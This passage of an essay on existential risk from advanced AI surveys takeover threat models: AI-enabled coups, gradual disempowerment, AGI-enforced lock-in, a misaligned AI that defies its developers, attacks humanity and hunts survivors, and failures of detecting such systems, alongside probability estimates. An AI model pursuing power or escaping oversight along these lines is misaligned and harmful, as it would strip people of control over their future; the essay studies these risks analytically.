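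*AI 2027* describes much of this. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent blind and defenceless, and ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Hardliners in Beijing want action against Taiwan, where one company makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also seeks a treaty and later offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the American president agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that there is no reason to stop while they are winning.

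The decision to attack is the doubtful step in this scenario. Researchers at RAND examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that none was likely to trigger one directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further safeguards.

These are good reasons, but the prospect of a decisive lead weakens deterrence, which works because each side expects to be able to retaliate. A government that believes its nuclear weapons will be useless next year has less reason to wait. But attacking now would invite retaliation from weapons that certainly work, and the defeat it was meant to prevent might never happen, because the forecast about AI is uncertain. Most governments would probably hesitate, though a false alarm or a very frightened leader might be enough to cause an attack.

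This scenario could happen without an intelligence explosion, because fear of one could lead a state to start a war over a rival's AI programme that was about to stall. If RAND is right about nuclear weapons, the war would probably cause an enormous number of deaths and perhaps the collapse of civilisation, but not extinction. It would then count as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could not rebuild.

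### Seizure of power by a small group

People who try to seize a country normally need many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup that failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If machines did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a refusal like that would matter much less.

Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the most advanced AI systems could threaten existing institutions, for example by using AI to persuade key decision-makers. These people might be a company's leaders, a faction within a government, or a head of state and a few aides. They would first get better AI than anyone who might stop them has, either openly or in secret. They would use it to win over or outmanoeuvre the officials who could block them, and then automate the armed forces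 and the administration. After that, they would no longer need much public support.

Solving the alignment problem could make a coup easier. Agent-4 is dangerous because it does not do what OpenBrain wants, but a system that reliably obeyed its owners would be very useful to owners who wanted to seize power. A well-designed AI might refuse to help, but only if its developers had trained it to refuse their own requests too.

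This danger also appears in *AI 2027*, where the White House worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and sets up a joint oversight committee. Ten votes then decide the most important question in the story. Lifland thought three companies at a similar level would be much better for the balance of power than one. But he suspected even a small lead might grow during a fast intelligence explosion, partly because chips would be worth more to the company with the best AI, so it could buy them from its rivals.

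A group seizing one country is fairly easy to imagine. It is much harder to see how that group would come to rule every country, because other states have armies, nuclear weapons and AI systems of their own. A local dictatorship would be terrible for its people, but humanity as a whole would still be able to decide its future. Ordinary AI could be enough for the first coup, but to take over the rest of the world, the group would probably need the kind of lead that an intelligence explosion might provide. If it succeeded, nearly everyone would be disempowered. The rulers would have little reason to seek extinction, since they would presumably want to survive.

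### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a coup, a war or a hostile machine. Ordinary people have some power over economies, states and cultures because all three depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create things and pass them on. If AI can take over these roles more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

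Suppose a law firm replaces its junior staff with AI because a competitor has done so. Other businesses do the same, and wages fall as a share of the economy. The government then raises more of its revenue from a few companies that own AI systems and less from workers, so it has more reason to listen to the companies. Officials start using AI to draft policy because it does this better than they can. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, including arguments about whether to use AI in these ways. Each decision makes sense to whoever takes it, but eventually people no longer have the money, expertise or political weight to change direction.

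*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces one version of this process to a harsher outcome, in which displaced workers can no longer afford what they need to survive. Governments could prevent this by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, and people might live very comfortably without working. But they would depend on institutions that no longer needed them. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Some have felt little need to answer to their citizens, although Norway has stayed democratic.

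The most doubtful assumption is that people would let the process continue. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and they would probably demand protection long before they lost all influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose power. But mass unemployment and political unrest could interrupt that progress by destroying the demand for AI services or bringing to power a government that banned them.

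Competition weakens this objection but does not remove it. A country that restricted AI might fall behind its neighbours, and its leaders could decide they had no choice but to continue. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention would require international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new fundamental research. These are slow and difficult, but gradual change would leave more time for them than an explosion would.

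Kulveit and colleagues say that the loss of influence does not require any single transformative advance in AI. Refuting premise 1 would not rule out this scenario, though an intelligence explosion could shorten it from decades to a few years. The two kinds of risk can also combine, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where officials hand over one decision after another because the AI's advice is so good, and have almost no power left by the time it attacks.

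## What makes a loss unrecoverable

Premise 4 is that nobody could undo a loss of control. People have recovered from plagues, conquests and dictatorships many times, so someone who accepts the scenarios above still needs a reason to think this loss would be different.

A loss is irreversible in the sense premise 4 needs if it is very unlikely that anyone will ever restore most of what the future could have held. Deaths in war are permanent, but most wars are not irreversible in this sense, because they leave the survivors with a future about as promising as before. A loss can be irreversible even when recovery is possible. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the most important cases include rulers who could change society at any time but never will. Their subjects lose as much as they would if change were impossible.

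### Ord's three kinds and Bostrom's four

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. The dystopia could last without a tyrant, either because nearly everyone wants it under a shared mistaken ideology, or because competition keeps everyone in it even though nobody wants it, as in gradual disempowerment.

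Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts catastrophes by whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever have. Humanity might die out before that point, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a terrible form that nobody can repair (flawed realisation), or reach it in a good form and later ruin it (subsequent ruination).

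| What happens | Ord's kind | Bostrom's kind |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies in the next century | Extinction | Human extinction |
| Civilisation falls and never recovers | Unrecoverable collapse | Permanent stagnation |
| People live well but never get beyond today's technology | Depends on what they could have achieved | Permanent stagnation |
| Tyrants or machines run an advanced world badly forever | Unrecoverable dystopia | Flawed realisation |
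| A good, advanced civilisation destroys itself much later | Any of the three | Subsequent ruination |

The third row is the most controversial, because it classes a pleasant world that fails to advance as a disaster. Beard and Torres (2024) trace the earliest research on existential risk to an openly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, and this row reflects it. People who reject that worldview can drop the row and still accept the others.

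Extinction would be irreversible for the human species, but MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would probably rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. These are guesses, and the first would be much too optimistic if a superintelligence had caused the extinction and still controlled the planet.

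### Some hard cases

A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million alive. It would be far worse than any disaster in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors and their descendants never recovered.

A change can be irreversible without being a catastrophe. Suppose that nobody dies, but a world government takes power and no one can ever remove it. If it bans dissent and keeps most people miserable, the future has lost most of its value. If it only enforces a ban on slavery and nuclear war, and leaves everything else to elections, its permanence might be a good thing.

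It is harder to judge a world where humans live comfortably as dependants of machines they cannot overrule. They are disempowered by definition, but whether this is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future's value lies in self-government, or in achievements the machines prevent. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, thinks that getting stuck like this should count as one even if billions of people have good lives. The comfort is also insecure, because people could do nothing if the machines stopped treating them well in, say, the year 5000.

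Finally, the share of the future lost to a temporary collapse depends on how long that future would have been. Suppose civilisation falls and recovers after 10,000 years. About 400 generations would live without modern medicine, but the gap would take up only 0.01% of a 100-million-year future. If something else would have ended civilisation after 20,000 years anyway, the gap would take up half. It also matters whether the recovery lasts, since Bostrom counts an endless cycle of collapse and recovery as permanent stagnation.

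### Whether eight million survivors could recover

The survivors would have to stay alive before they could rebuild. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, is mainly about whether they would stay alive. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's modern systems for food, water, power, transport, communication and government failing at the same time for more than six months.

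Rodriguez's main argument is that a scattered population is very hard to wipe out. Suppose the eight million live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. That chance rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000 and to 92% with eight groups of a million, but she doesn't believe that groups this large would be so fragile. She estimates that 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes would be enough to repopulate the Earth. Today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

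Most people in rich countries don't know how to grow their own food. Fit and well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived well, such as the Arctic, where the Franklin expedition lost more than 100 men. But one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez also expects leftover supplies to give a smaller population a "grace period" of one to ten years to learn. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, so eight million people would have a large margin of safety.

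These estimates are rough. Rodriguez spent only five to ten hours on the section about surviving the first years without modern systems, and she calls her work a first step. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests she may still have spent more time on the question than anyone else.

A Happier World, a video channel that summarises MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*, considers whether people could rebuild after a disaster that killed 99% of them. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy, buildings to use and books to read, and probably some engineers and chemists among them. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, although it had help from the rest of Japan. Rome is a better comparison for a society that has lost its outside support,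 and it took 1,400 years to exceed its ancient peak.

Eight million people would have a tenth as many specialists and would probably take longer to recover. At 1% growth a year, they would number eight billion again after about 700 years. At 0.1%, a more realistic rate for a farming society, it would take about 7,000 years. They would have plenty of farmland, since they could choose the best fields from land that now feeds a thousand times as many people. A nuclear winter might make much of it useless at first, but Rodriguez expects that to last a decade at most.

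Fuel is a bigger worry. The first industrial revolution ran on coal, and people have already burned much of the coal that is easy to reach. A Happier World reports that without it, 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise. Ord is more optimistic. He argues in *The Precipice* that abandoned mines would be easier to work than the ones people had in the eighteenth century, and that ruined cities would be full of metal that has already been smelted. Both could be right about collapses at different dates, because Ord's argument becomes weaker the more coal people burn beforehand.

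The researcher Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on the video that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He thinks the ethical and political systems that would dominate the recovered world matter more. A slave society with all of today's technology would have recovered in population and wealth but might still have lost most of what people hope for from the future.

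### When the cause of the collapse remains

These arguments assume that the survivors face hunger, disease and bad weather. A hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, might still be there after the initial disaster.

Rodriguez's calculation treats each group's fate as independent of the others, and she warns that it underestimates the risk if their fates are linked, as they would be if an enemy hunted survivors. If there is a 20% chance that the enemy can find and kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 20%, whether there are eight groups or 8,000. Even if it found only half of the remaining groups every ten years, 8,000 groups would last about 130 years.

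Some things that would help people after a natural disaster would also become dangerous. Rodriguez is more confident of survival if scattered groups can communicate over long distances and find one another, but an enemy could listen to their radios and track the groups. A working power station would be easier to find than a village. An AI that didn't care whether humans existed, but wanted no rivals, could leave farms alone and destroy anything more advanced. Humanity would then survive for as long as it stayed weak. In Ord's terms this would be an unrecoverable collapse, even if the survivors had all the knowledge, coal and farmland they needed to rebuild.

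All this depends on the AI outlasting the society it attacked. RAND lists the ability to keep running without human maintenance as one of its four requirements for extinction. An AI that attacked too early might lose its electricity within weeks, and the survivors would then face only the problems Rodriguez studied. The same is largely true of a war or a terrorist attack, because human attackers need food and power too. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for an AI with its own robots, mines and factories, like the one in *AI 2027*, than for most kinds of misuse.

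### How advanced AI could make lock-in possible

An enemy that remains could also rule people without destroying their civilisation. Lock-in is a state of the world that lasts for a very long time and that nobody inside it can reverse. Many rulers have wanted this, and all have failed, because they died, their heirs had different ideas, their soldiers changed sides, new inventions made other people powerful, or foreigners invaded.

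In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, could remove the main causes of such failures. MacAskill summarises how a dominant state could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The state would train an AGI whose goal is to uphold the constitution, then give it control of the police and army or build military robots that obey it. The state would also store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all.

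The AIs that handle daily enforcement have to keep learning, and their goals might shift as they do. To guard against this, the state can occasionally reload the original AGI and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on judges born two centuries later.

The rulers might not die either. MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would have had no successor to denounce him and no officers with different views to plot against him. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect on living rulers.

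Such a regime also would not need to win its subjects' consent. Machines would work and fight for it, so it could do without people's labour and obedience. Or it could shape its subjects' preferences so that they always sincerely supported it, and then it would not need secret police. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too.

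New inventions and foreign enemies would still threaten a regime. Inventions would stop causing upheavals once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything there was to discover. A world government would have no foreign enemies. If there were several regimes, each might last indefinitely if defence became so much easier than attack that none could conquer another.

A regime doesn't need all of this on its first day. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each of these periods carries a 10% risk that the government falls, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which together last more than 10,000 years. If the risk were 10% every decade instead, its chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. Even with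 lengthening periods, the government would eventually fall unless it kept reducing the risk per period, which no past regime has managed for long. If the risk halved each period, the government would have about an 80% chance of never falling.

### Reasons to doubt lock-in

The most common objection is that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade, as nearly everything has so far. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but always ends up in one slot. The example shows that a long period of change can end, but not that history will follow the same pattern. His better argument is that death, unreliable heirs and new technology caused much of the past change, and that AI could remove all three causes.

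The plan also requires someone to solve the alignment problem almost perfectly. A state can't use an AI to preserve its constitution for a million years unless it can reliably give the AI the goals it intends. If it tried and failed, it might hand power to a misaligned AI, which would have the same reasons to make its rule permanent and might be better at doing so.

Perfect copying preserves the original AGI but doesn't help it apply its constitution to things nobody had imagined when it was trained. If James Madison were revived today, he would have firm views on a standing army but might have none on whether ten thousand copies of one mind should get ten thousand votes. If the AGI learns enough to answer such questions, its values may drift, and if it doesn't, it may make mistakes that weaken the regime. This problem seems more serious for locking in a detailed set of laws than for locking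 in a simple aim, such as keeping one group in power.

Rulers may also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could give up power or think hard about his values, but expects this to be less likely without anyone to argue with him. People who seize control of the world are probably more sadistic and narcissistic than average, so it would be unwise to rely on them to change their minds.

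The word "lock-in" is also imprecise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as a moment after which there is much less uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. MacAskill considers this the best definition available, but notes that it doesn't specify how much the uncertainty must fall. He even thinks America's founders might turn out to have made some of their values last an extremely long time, if the United States builds superintelligence first and bases new institutions on those values. Premise 4 depends on the much stronger claim that nobody could change those institutions.

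Although MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, he thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. One of his reasons is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into dominance, so premise 4 is more plausible if premise 1 is true.

### Lost potential or lost expected value

Ord and Bostrom both define existential catastrophe in terms of the destruction of humanity's potential. Greaves tries several ways of making "potential" precise. One is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, even extinction would destroy no potential, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble an extinct humanity atom by atom.

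Potential might instead mean how well things would go on average if humanity acted as wisely as it could. Greaves rejects this too, because many catastrophes are catastrophes because people are not expected to act wisely. A permanent dictatorship, for example, would still be a catastrophe even if everything would be fine were everyone, including the dictator, to do the right thing.

She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, measured against a baseline in which everyone dies at once and painlessly. Expected value here is calculated using the probabilities that the available evidence supports. A "large fraction" might be 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The word "permanent" excludes a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them for some decades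 and dies, after which life returns to normal. That could be as bad as extinction, but it would leave the future after it intact.

The words "brings about" matter because a catastrophe can happen before most people know about it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose subjects hope to overthrow it, while only its inner circle knows that AI has made it permanent. If the subjects learned the truth, their expectations would collapse, but the catastrophe would have happened years earlier, when the dictatorship took over. *AI 2027* has a similar gap between the point of no return and the killing.

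A comment on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* criticises a similar definition in that paper, the loss of most expected value, for depending entirely on the word "value", which the commenter finds opaque. Greaves's definition is open to the same objection. Two people who agree on every fact about a world of comfortable dependants could still disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred. The older definition does little better, because they could disagree about that world's potential for the same reason.

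The definitions conflict in a case that Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, life under the regime 2 and the best future 100, and that the expected value of the future was 80 before the takeover. The takeover reduces that expected value to about 3, a fall of 96%, so it is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition. But a future worth 100 is still possible, so the takeover is not an existential catastrophe if potential means the best that could still happen.

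Suppose the regime then removes the last weakness in its defences. The best possible future drops from 100 to 2, so on the "potential" definition this is when the catastrophe happens. Expected value drops only from about 3 to 2, because recovery was already unlikely. If premise 4 required the chance of recovery to be exactly zero, it would fail in nearly every scenario, including this regime's first day in power. It makes more sense to ask how small the chance has become, and to try to prevent the takeover while expected value is still 80.

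## How likely people think it is, and how they reach their numbers

Published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity run from well under 1% to above 50%. People reach these numbers by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, surveying large numbers of experts, or giving their own judgement. Most of the estimates don't require premise 1, since they cover loss of control whether or not AI improved explosively, so they should be somewhat higher than the chance that all four factual premises hold.

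### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The steps concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans, and understand what power would let them do. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened, then multiplied the probabilities together. The last two columns below show his first five figures lowered and raised by 12 percentage points.

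| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 68% | 92% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 28% | 52% |
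| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1.4%** | **14%** |

Two people could easily differ by 24 percentage points on each of these steps, and their totals would then differ tenfold. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures, he got totals of about 1% and 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%; adding eight points to each of the first five steps would be enough.

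Progress since 2021 also makes the first figure look low. If the first two steps were certain and Carlsmith's other figures stayed the same, the total would be about 10%.

Much of his remaining optimism comes from the fifth step. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought that disasters on that scale might lead to recalls, new laws or even global bans before people lost control for good. He noted that very rapid progress would leave less time for these responses, so someone who accepts premise 1 should probably put the fifth step above 40%.

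Carlsmith also listed ways that multiplying the steps' probabilities can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower final probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the steps were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, although by then he was used to thinking in six.

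Carlsmith's calculation depends on each premise assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Thorstad drops that assumption when he restates the premises. This is harmless for testing each claim separately, but multiplying the resulting probabilities would make the total too low, because power-seeking AI is much more likely in a world where unsafe systems are already attractive to use.

### Starting from survival

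In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. They find four main possibilities:

- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
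- Some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity needs only one of these to hold, so Cappelen and his co-authors compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. But they see a problem with each. The talent and money going into AI make a scientific barrier less likely, and a ban would need the whole world to give up AI's benefits. Powerful AI might come into conflict with people over scarce resources, or over attempts to control it. Detection would have to be almost perfectly reliable.

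The last problem depends on how long detection has to work. If detection had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 4% chance of failing by 2070 and a 95% chance within 3,000 years. *AI Survival Stories* considers a period of a few thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues rely on that timescale in a reply to critics when they defend their doubts about deterring powerful AI. Their totals therefore aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Their idea of destruction is also narrower, because it leaves out a world where AI holds political control but people still run their own lives.

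Carlsmith multiplies the chances that each step towards catastrophe happens, while the survival method multiplies the chances that each protection fails, so the reader has to find different claims convincing in each. Suppose a sceptic distrusts all specific stories about the future and gives each one a 30% chance. With Carlsmith's six steps, she gets a 0.07% chance of catastrophe. With the four survival stories, each protection has a 70% chance of failing, so she gets 24%, even though she has learned nothing more about AI.

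This is a good reply to critics who dismiss catastrophe as speculative without explaining why they expect to survive, but it doesn't establish that destruction is the right default. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the method as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways to be saved. That assumes a great deal, since people would not need saving from an AI that never wanted power. The list of ways to survive may also omit some, such as several powerful AI systems keeping one another in check. Any such omission makes the estimated risk of catastrophe too high, just as any route to catastrophe that Carlsmith omitted makes his estimate too low.

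The protections might also fail together. If each has a 50% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. Now suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each protection has a 20% chance of holding if progress is fast and an 80% chance if it is slow. Each still holds half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail rises to about 21%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the relations between the protections make catastrophe more likely than it first appears, even for someone who has no idea how reliable each one is.

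### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The questions were nearly the same as in earlier years (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). For one question, respondents divided 100% probability among five kinds of impact, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

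In a summary quoted by DailyAI, AI Impacts reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or more across four questions. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

A median doesn't show how worried the most worried people are. If seven researchers out of ten answer 5% and the other three answer 50%, the median is 5% but the mean is 18.5%. If those three answer 10% instead, the median is still 5% and the mean falls to 6.5%. The median is a better guide to the typical researcher because a few very high answers can raise the mean a lot.

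"Extremely bad" can cover more than extinction, and a form with five boxes may encourage people to put at least a little probability in each. Even a large survey can't remove a bias that most respondents share. Someone who knows how to train a neural network also doesn't necessarily know how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

### A tournament in which few people changed their minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They explained their forecasts to one another and could earn money by being persuasive. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, as 6% among the specialists and 1% among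 the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI. A commenter on the announcement lists the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI as 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

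Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the announcement. They said the work took longer than they expected, feedback could take more than a week, and many people had lost energy by the time the two groups met. The groups also differed from the start. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general.

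The results so far don't favour either the superforecasters or the specialists, though the superforecasters' record would normally be a reason to trust them more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, the superforecasters by more, and overestimated progress in green technology, the specialists by more. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on existential risk.

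The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public. When they asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower, which is a reason to be cautious about all such numbers. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, because the specialists already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still turn 5% into 0.005%.

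### Hubinger, Hinton and the charge of being unscientific

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, then put the risk that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at over 10%. Soon afterwards Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor. This means he finds 10% a plausible estimate, which is a weaker claim than saying that the risk is 10%.

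Both men know the technology very well, and Hubinger works at a company whose most advanced models outsiders can't examine. But nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. A single number also gives critics little to argue with. Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith can point to the step they think is wrong, but they can't tell from a bare 10% whether its author is mainly worried about fast progress, bad training or weak governments.

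In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that human-level AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts, but after seventy years they still can't make the parts sustain one another. He argues that AI systems have likewise improved pieces of their own software under human direction without coming close to a process that keeps itself going. He thinks those who predict an intelligence explosion must explain how optimising for a set goal could produce new concepts such as calculus or general relativity.

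This is a reason to doubt premise 1, but it works better against confident predictions than against a 10% estimate. People who give extinction a 10% chance think it probably won't happen, and they need only think that Klainerman might be wrong. His complaint about "unwarranted certainty" is less fair to them than to people who say that AI will kill us all.

These numbers are not scientific measurements. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain. But refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. Carlsmith points out that people's actions express bets about the future, and a government that spends nothing on preventing loss of control is acting as though the danger were small.

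### An event that leaves nobody to record it

People usually estimate the chance of a rare disaster from how often it has happened. Human extinction has never happened, but that would be true in any world where someone was alive to make the estimate.

If 1,024 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of extinction every century, about one would still have people on it after a thousand years. Its historians would find ten centuries without an extinction. If the chance were only 1% a century, about 926 planets would survive, and the historians on every one of them would find the same record. Survivors therefore see an unbroken history of survival whether they have been safe or extremely lucky.

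It is less clear whether they can learn anything from being alive at all. If they knew that half the planets were safe and half were dangerous, they should bet on living on a safe one, because survivors on safe planets would outnumber survivors on dangerous ones by more than 900 to 1. But if all the planets faced the same unknown risk, every survivor would find herself alive whether that risk was high or low. Philosophers disagree about whether her survival should then reassure her.

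For AI, the lack of relevant history is probably a bigger problem than this selection effect. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, but AI systems that can do serious research have existed for perhaps three. Smaller accidents are more informative because people survive to study them. The Hugging Face break-in provides some evidence of how AI agents behave when their restrictions fail, but it can't show how often such failures would end in extinction.

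The same difficulty makes it impossible to reward good forecasters properly. If someone gives extinction within ten years a 90% chance and is right, nobody will be alive to reward him. Survival would be evidence against his forecast, but it would barely help to distinguish a forecast of 10% from one of 1%. These imply survival chances of 90% and 99%, so a safe decade is only 1.1 times as likely if the lower forecast is right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried paying people partly for how well they predicted *other participants'* forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction, but people who are good at predicting others' forecasts may not be good at predicting extinction itself.

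Unlike extinction, disempowerment could leave billions of people alive who would know which forecasters had been right, although they could no longer do much with that knowledge.

### Making sense of the spread

The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. The highest figure below comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who told CBS News what he would expect if nobody restrained the race to build superintelligent robots.

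| Source | What the estimate covers | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Carlsmith | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or something similarly bad | Depends on the question | Median 5% or more |
| Hubinger | AI "could kill all humans" | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Tegmark | Loss of control after an unrestrained race | Next few decades | "Way above 50%" |

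Tegmark and the superforecasters could almost agree if they expected people to lose control of AI but survive, or governments to stop the race. Even careful writers sometimes confuse extinction with other outcomes. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, compared the tournament's figures with Ord's total of about one in six, which covers all existential catastrophes, including ones that people survive.

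Averaging the table would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning. The disagreement also doesn't show that the danger is negligible. To get from 5% to one in a million, someone would have to be almost certain that a particular step fails. Forecasters who gave the mathematics result a 2.3% chance three years before it happened should be wary of that much certainty about AI. For the same reason, 10% is not an established expert finding. Evidence could change people's minds on some of the points they disagree about, such as whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. Two people who trace their disagreement to that step can at least look for the same evidence.

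## Why human extinction would be bad, and who denies it

Premise 5 is that the result would be bad beyond the harm to people alive at the time. The best-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The online profile *Derek Parfit* points out that everybody agrees the first is the best and the third is the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

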